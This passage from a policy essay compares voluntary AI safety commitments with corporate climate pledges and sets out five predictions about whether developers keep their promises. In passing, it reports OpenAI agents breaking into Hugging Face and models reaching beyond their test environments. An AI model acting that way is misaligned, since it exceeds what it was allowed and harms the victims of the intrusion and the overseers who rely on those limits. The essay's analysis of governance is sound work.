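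The bill is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though Maloy is its only formal Republican supporter. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the government's safety standards would not apply until the summer of 2028. Until then, the main American check on a frontier developer would still be the developer's own safety framework.

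## What the climate record predicts for AI safety commitments

As long as frontier developers can rewrite the frameworks that American law enforces, how safely they behave depends largely on how well they keep voluntary promises.

### How much voluntary AI commitments are worth

In February 2025, as companies hurried to publish frameworks for the Paris summit, forecaster Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* defended such commitments as a good place to start. Legislators find it hard to write rules for a technology that nobody understands well, and a voluntary phase shows them which practices work. Airlines, for example, adopted safety standards through their trade associations before regulators made them law.

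A pledge can also gain legal force without a statute. A court deciding whether a company was negligent will often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers have adopted a safeguard, a developer that skipped it will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

Wildeford expected stronger measures than voluntary commitments to become necessary soon, partly because companies can back out at will. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Careful companies also fall behind careless ones. And societies usually learn safety from disasters. A 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe could be too large to learn from.

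The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic AI risks, published *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* just after the Seoul summit of May 2024. The paper called voluntary frameworks useful as one layer of defence, but argued that companies could break them without serious repercussions, so safety advocates should put most of their political effort into binding law. McKenna (2022) had similarly argued that emissions kept rising despite companies' pledges to cut them because the pledges were voluntary.

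One reader of the newsletter replied that a company that breaks a pledge looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, may be liable for deceptive advertising or for misleading shareholders, and has to dismantle the teams it built around the policy. This has proved partly right, since California is now suing OpenAI over what it told the public about its safety practices. But Anthropic avoided most of these consequences when it dropped its promise to pause, because it changed the text openly before any model had tested the promise.

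The most favourable precedents come from industries that police themselves. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) study aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia were key to improving safety. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in AI too, because the companies have the expertise and the money. Most of their recommendations are for consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety body.

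Voluntary self-policing in the nuclear industry depends partly on law. In an essay on insurance and liability for AI, Reddy describes how the Price-Anderson Act made American nuclear operators share the cost of one another's accidents. If an accident cost $10 billion more than the insurance covered, and the law spread the bill equally over 100 reactors, a company with five reactors would owe $500 million even if the accident happened at another company's plant. That gives it a strong reason to support an industry body that inspects other companies' plants. No AI developer owes anything when a rival's model does damage. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that self-policing works when combined with shared liability, but much weaker evidence that it works alone.

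The White House accord of September 2026 revived the argument. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still define their own oversight. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that the accord had no penalties or timeline, and that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes (Khanna, 2026). The companies have since agreed on a timeline.

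### Who has made the climate comparison

Few writers on AI have compared safety commitments with climate pledges in any detail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers working on domestic safety rules usually draw on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance.

A 2023 commentary in the Maine newspaper Press Herald did compare AI commitments with climate pledges, a month after the first White House AI commitments. It cited the Paris Agreement as a warning that countries with good intentions still compete, and that voluntary commitments tend to offer "false assurance". *Anti-Regulatory AI*, discussed below, makes a similar complaint without the climate parallel.

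The essay *Safetywashing* adapts the idea of greenwashing to AI, starting from a two-acre butterfly preserve that Chevron spends little to maintain and many millions to advertise. The essay also grants that greenwashing can do some good, since hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably help the environment a little. An article on "AI washing" carried by AM 870 The Answer attributes the problem in both fields to a lack of common standards, and reports more than 200 sets of AI principles and guidelines by 2023.

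### Where the comparison holds

The incentives for AI safety are much like those for cutting emissions. A developer that spends two months improving its filters loses two months of sales, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders who avoid being hacked. Its rivals may not follow. In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that development should slow down, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

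Outsiders can also see little in either case, because they depend on a company's own figures for most of its emissions and on an AI developer's own reports for most of its safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment for this reason.

Voluntary safety work may delay law, as voluntary emissions cuts can. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes companies using safety evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators from legal requirements towards voluntary standards. The packaging experiment described earlier suggests that this tactic works best when a whole industry takes part, which is much easier to arrange among a dozen developers than among thousands of emitters.

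Some companies, including Microsoft and Google, have made both climate and AI safety pledges. Those two let their emissions rise when the AI boom made their climate targets more expensive to meet. Safety commitments could also limit their growth from AI, so this is some of the most direct evidence of how they treat promises that conflict with growth. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a dangerous model can drive away customers, and a missed climate target seldom does.

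### Where it breaks down

About 1,250 of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies have net-zero targets, while only about a dozen companies have frontier safety frameworks, few enough to negotiate with one another. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers.

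A single defector matters more in AI, however. If ten equal emitters pledge to halve their emissions and one does nothing, the total still falls by 45%. If nine of ten developers guard a dangerous model and the tenth lets criminals use an equally capable one, the precautions of the nine may protect the public very little.

AI risk also has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard, and that capabilities change so fast that what a pre-release audit needs to cover keeps changing. People can even disagree about whether a feature makes a model safer or more dangerous. Mistral, which failed the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose openness to outside scrutiny Mistral considers a safeguard (*AI companies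 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

On the other hand, AI harm is easier to trace than climate harm. Nobody can blame a particular flood on the brewery's gas burners, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are known to be OpenAI's. By the end of September OpenAI faced a class action over the break-in, as Duball reported, and California sued in November. Wildeford's route to liability through negligence is therefore more promising for AI than for climate, at least for harms small enough that courts still function afterward.

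Feedback also arrives faster on AI commitments than on net-zero pledges. Three of the accord's six signatories had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments by the time they signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By then, Anthropic had revised its scaling policy eight times in under three years, including five times in 2026. We should learn a lot about AI commitments in the next two years, whereas everyone who signed a net-zero pledge for 2050 may be gone before it comes due.

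The five predictions below rest on incentives that emitters and AI developers share.

### Companies keep cheap promises more often than costly ones

If outsiders can't tell a serious programme from a well-written web page, a company gets similar credit for either, and the web page costs less.

The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026) reports that most large American companies have published a climate target, but 58% of those with targets for their direct emissions have not meaningfully cut those emissions since 2021. Among companies with targets for Scope 3 emissions, which include those from suppliers and the use of their products, the figure is 62%.

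The AI record so far supports this prediction. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments reported what their models can do, but only one published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. Some of that gap may exist because companies keep their security measures secret. Contrary to the prediction, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a framework nine months after the deadline, though writing one costs very little compared with training a model.

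### Companies revise promises before they bind

A company can avoid missing a target by changing it in advance, which counts as a policy update rather than a failure. This becomes more attractive as the deadline approaches and the cost of meeting the target becomes clear.

When 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its emissions target for that year, and the airline had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Among American companies with emissions targets, 83% had revised at least one before its target year, and nearly three times as many revisions lowered the target as raised it.

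This prediction has also held so far. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that the four developers that weakened their promises to pause were "moving the goalposts". Anthropic weakened its promise two weeks after reporting that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

The best evidence that AI developers will keep their safety commitments is OpenAI's treatment of Astra. The company rated the model "Critical" for hacking without first loosening the definition, though this delayed it by a few weeks at most. Nobody has yet seen a developer reach a threshold, face a delay of many months under its own rules, and keep those rules unchanged.

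Some revisions are improvements. Developers wrote their first frameworks in 2023 with little idea of how to test for the dangers they described, and holding them to a bad test would help nobody. But the most important changes relaxed the duty to stop, which supports the prediction.

### Announcements earn more than misses cost

Companies publicize their pledges but usually not their failures to meet them, which they have a strong incentive to keep quiet about. According to an op-ed from the NewClimate Institute, the system "rewards ambition over action".

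Companies that announced 2020 climate targets gained modestly in media coverage and environmental ratings, while the media covered only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Investors may respond less favorably. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, used generative AI to identify 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards. Prices fell more when the company's disclosure was more credible, and the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more.

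One reading is that investors expect a credible pledge to cost the company money and can roughly tell which pledges are credible. If so, public praise is a poor sign that a safety commitment is serious, and a fall in the developer's share price would be a better one.

The AI evidence is mixed. The accord's signatories got a White House lunch and the president's praise for their "tremendous self-policing", and the eight companies that missed the Seoul deadline faced no penalty because the commitments contain none. OpenAI does face serious consequences for events in 2026, but the lawsuits followed a break-in. Without the victim, probably nobody would have sued over the broken internal policies that California now cites. So far, developers have faced few consequences for missing a promise unless somebody was hurt.

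Public listings could change how AI companies treat their safety commitments. A company that sells shares can be liable for misleading investors, so its lawyers have a reason to check old promises. The company may then keep those promises or delete them.

### Coalitions thin out when politics turns

A coalition's membership list shows hostile politicians whom to target, and a member can leave while keeping its own policy. Six of the largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within about a month, and the alliance closed less than a year later.

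Nothing like this has happened in AI. The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with four members, and GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. None of the companies formally withdrew from their commitments to the Biden White House when the Trump administration took office and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

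This prediction remains untested, however, because AI companies haven't faced the political pressure that banks did. Republican attorneys general threatened the banks for belonging to a climate group, whereas the Trump administration has opposed binding AI rules and praised voluntary ones, so joining an AI safety pledge has been politically safe. The accord has six signatures against Seoul's 20, but the White House invited a narrower group, so the smaller number isn't evidence that companies have become less willing to join.

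An agreement among AI developers to slow down together would be more exposed to antitrust challenges than the banks' net-zero alliance was, because it would directly limit what competitors produce.

### Pledges last longer when law fixes the same terms

A law that sets the same terms as a company's pledge makes those terms harder to abandon, because rivals can no longer gain by ignoring them and the company can't rewrite them alone.

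The climate evidence is suggestive but lacks a clean comparison. Aldy and colleagues found that corporate targets often mirror government goals, and that some firms base their internal carbon prices on existing carbon taxes and trading systems. All 24 members of the U.S. Climate Alliance, many of which have written their climate policies into state law, stood by their targets after the second U.S. withdrawal from Paris, while the banks' purely voluntary alliance collapsed. But states and banks differ in many other ways. Legal requirements can also be withdrawn, as when the EU deleted companies' duty to adopt a climate plan before any company had to comply.

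The AI record is mixed. Two months after Anthropic put what California's law requires into a separate document, it removed its promise to pause, which fits the prediction. It has also signed the EU's code of practice, which contains a similar promise that a regulator can ask about. But the EU has been able to impose fines for only four months, and California's law lets each developer set its own terms.

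The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did so, outsiders could compare how well signatories kept the same promises before and after they became law.

### What would refute the predictions

Each prediction could fail by December 2028.

| Prediction | So far | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep cheap promises more often than costly ones | Borne out | The accord's signatories hold back models when their outside auditors find serious faults about as reliably as they hire auditors |
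| Companies revise promises before they bind | Borne out | Most developers that reach their highest thresholds delay a release by three months or more, under wording at least a year old |
| Announcements earn more than misses cost | Mixed | Regulators, investors or large customers penalise several developers for broken promises that harmed nobody |
| Coalitions thin out when politics turns | Untested | A government makes membership of a safety coalition costly, and nearly all members are still there a year later |
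| Pledges last longer when law fixes the same terms | Mixed | Developers weaken safeguards that a law spells out as often as purely voluntary ones |

The coalition prediction may still be untested in 2028, because testing it requires a government to turn against the developers' joint safety work. The test of costly promises may also be hard to run, because auditors' reports could stay private. Outsiders could then see a delayed release but not a fault that the company ignored.

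### A direction, not a probability

Of the companies with 2020 emissions targets, 61% are known to have met them, or 88% of those that reported an outcome. For several reasons, these rates do not imply that an AI developer has a 61–88% chance of keeping its safety commitments.

The figures cover fairly easy climate targets that came due during the pandemic, and an equally careful count of harder targets would have given a different number. A promise to hold back a profitable AI model applies only if a test finds danger, and keeping it could then cost billions of dollars at once.

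A company can also keep a promise without having changed its behaviour because of it, and estimates of how much pledges change behaviour are less settled. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, found little evidence that adopting a net-zero target leads to large or immediate emissions cuts. Their estimates are consistent with gradual reductions, and they reject the view that the targets are purely empty. Gradual improvement can be worth having over the decades before 2050, but it may arrive too late in AI, where the best models change every few months.

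Even an accurate average wouldn't show how developers affect one another. Suppose ten developers each have a 60% chance of keeping a promise. If they decide independently, about six will keep it, and the chance that all ten do is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If they all watch the same rival and move together, there is a 60% chance that all ten keep it and a 40% chance that none do, so the average is still 60%. In climate policy the average is most of what matters, because emissions add up. When one careless developer can do most of the damage, the chance that all ten keep the promise matters far more, and climate figures can't show whether that chance is nearer 0.6% or 60%.

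The climate record is a better guide to which commitments AI companies are more likely to keep than to how often they will keep them, because the incentives behind that ordering can be checked in both fields. Disclosure costs a company little, holding back a profitable product costs it a lot, and the company usually controls the wording of its own promises. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a developer will sign a contract with an auditor more readily than it will cancel a release on the auditor's advice, though we can't infer from these incentives how likely either is. The incentives are a weaker guide where AI differs from climate, so the prediction that missed commitments will go unpunished deserves the least confidence, because a victim who can identify the company responsible can sue it.
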